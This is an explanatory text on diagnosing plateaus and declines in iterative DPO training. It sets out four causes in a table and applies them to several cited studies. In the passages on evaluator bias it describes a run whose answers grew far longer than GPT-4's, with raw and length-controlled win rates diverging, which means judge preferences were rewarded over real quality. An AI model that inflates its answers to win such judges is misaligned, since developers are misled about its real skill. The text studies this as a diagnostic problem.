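Four explanations for a plateau are easy to confuse. The model may have reached its fixed point, sampling error may cancel the gains, the model may have learned all it can from the prompts, or the evaluator may measure something other than what training improves.

When the training prompts stop producing useful preference pairs, the model has reached a fixed point only on those prompts. In DPO on problems with checkable answers, a prompt is useful only if the sampled answers include both a right and a wrong one. With eight attempts per problem, this happens 99 percent of the time if the model gets half of its attempts right, 34 percent if it gets 95 percent right, and 8 percent if it gets 99 percent right. Problems that the model almost never solves also rarely produce both kinds of answer. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024)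 reports a shortage of useful pairs from both very easy and very hard problems. When its training used a different fifth of a large mathematics dataset in each round, the model kept improving from round to round.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) offers the same explanation for a different task, following general instructions. Its method and a rival method both used the same prompts in every round, and both scores on AlpacaEval 2 fell in the third. The paper suggests that new prompts would help but does not test this.

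The explanations predict different measurements. In the table, "training judge" means whatever model or program chose the preferred responses.

| Cause | Training judge's score | Change in the model per round | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point reached | Flat on old and new prompts | Close to zero | A weaker permanent penalty, or a better target |
| Sampling error | Uneven or falling, and different for each seed | Still large | More comparisons per round, or smaller steps |
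| Exhausted prompts | High on training prompts, flat on new ones | Small on training prompts | New prompts of moderate difficulty |
| Evaluator bias | Still rising | Still large | A second evaluator, or a correction for length |

By these criteria, the decline in *TPMM-DPO* looks like sampling error. A mismatch between training and evaluation cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward model that labeled the later comparisons also scored the final answers, and the score it gave fell in the third round. Prompt reuse cannot be the whole explanation either, because the run without reversed verdicts kept improving. The run with reversed verdicts also got worse on prompts from a different dataset, where its win rate against the starting model rose from 54.2 to 57.4 percent and then fell to 51.1 percent.

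Evaluator bias fits the run whose answers were three times as long as GPT-4's. The raw and length-controlled win rates diverged in that run, and the other three explanations don't predict that.

The evidence on He and colleagues' iterative DPO is mixed. They used new prompts in each round, which makes exhaustion unlikely, and the model's answers kept getting longer, so it had not reached a fixed point. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose while its MT-Bench score fell, which could reflect either the judges' preferences or a real loss of skill on tasks it wasn't trained on. PairRM scores for each round's answers to held-out prompts would show whether training was still improving the objective it optimized.

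In the remaining case, Ahuja and colleagues' proofs, the main candidate explanations for the decline are sampling error and exhausted prompts, since a program does the scoring and a fixed point would not explain a decline. A developer can return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the failed round with a new random seed, then with more comparisons on the same prompts, and then with new prompts. If a new seed alone removes the decline, it was noise. If only extra comparisons remove it, the round had too little data, and if only new prompts do, the old ones were exhausted.
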